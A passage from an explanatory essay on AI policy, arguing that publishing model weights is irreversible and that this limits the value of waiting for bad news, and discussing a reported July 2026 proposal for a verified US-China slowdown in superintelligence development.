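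Models with published weights are different because anyone who has downloaded the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can keep a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer can stop distributing the files, and a government can forbid their use, but neither can recall the copies. Publication is therefore physically irreversible, even if a better model later makes the old one less attractive.

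This limits how high q can be. Suppose a government would certainly act on bad news, but acting would be useless if the weights had already spread through publication or theft. In the remedy example, waiting is better only if the chance that the weights spread first is below one in six. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 20, that chance has to be below about 2%.

Proposals for an international slowdown are meant to raise q by getting rivals to slow down too. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, with a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, Axios' *First look* reported. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights so outsiders could check their work. Verification could make each side more willing to hold back, because it could see whether the other was doing the same.

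The proposal is a recommendation, not an agreement, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, acknowledged that its audience would probably not listen. It is therefore no evidence that governments would hold back after bad news. It also concerns the pace of future development, and even if both countries adopted it, they could not recall weights that were already public.
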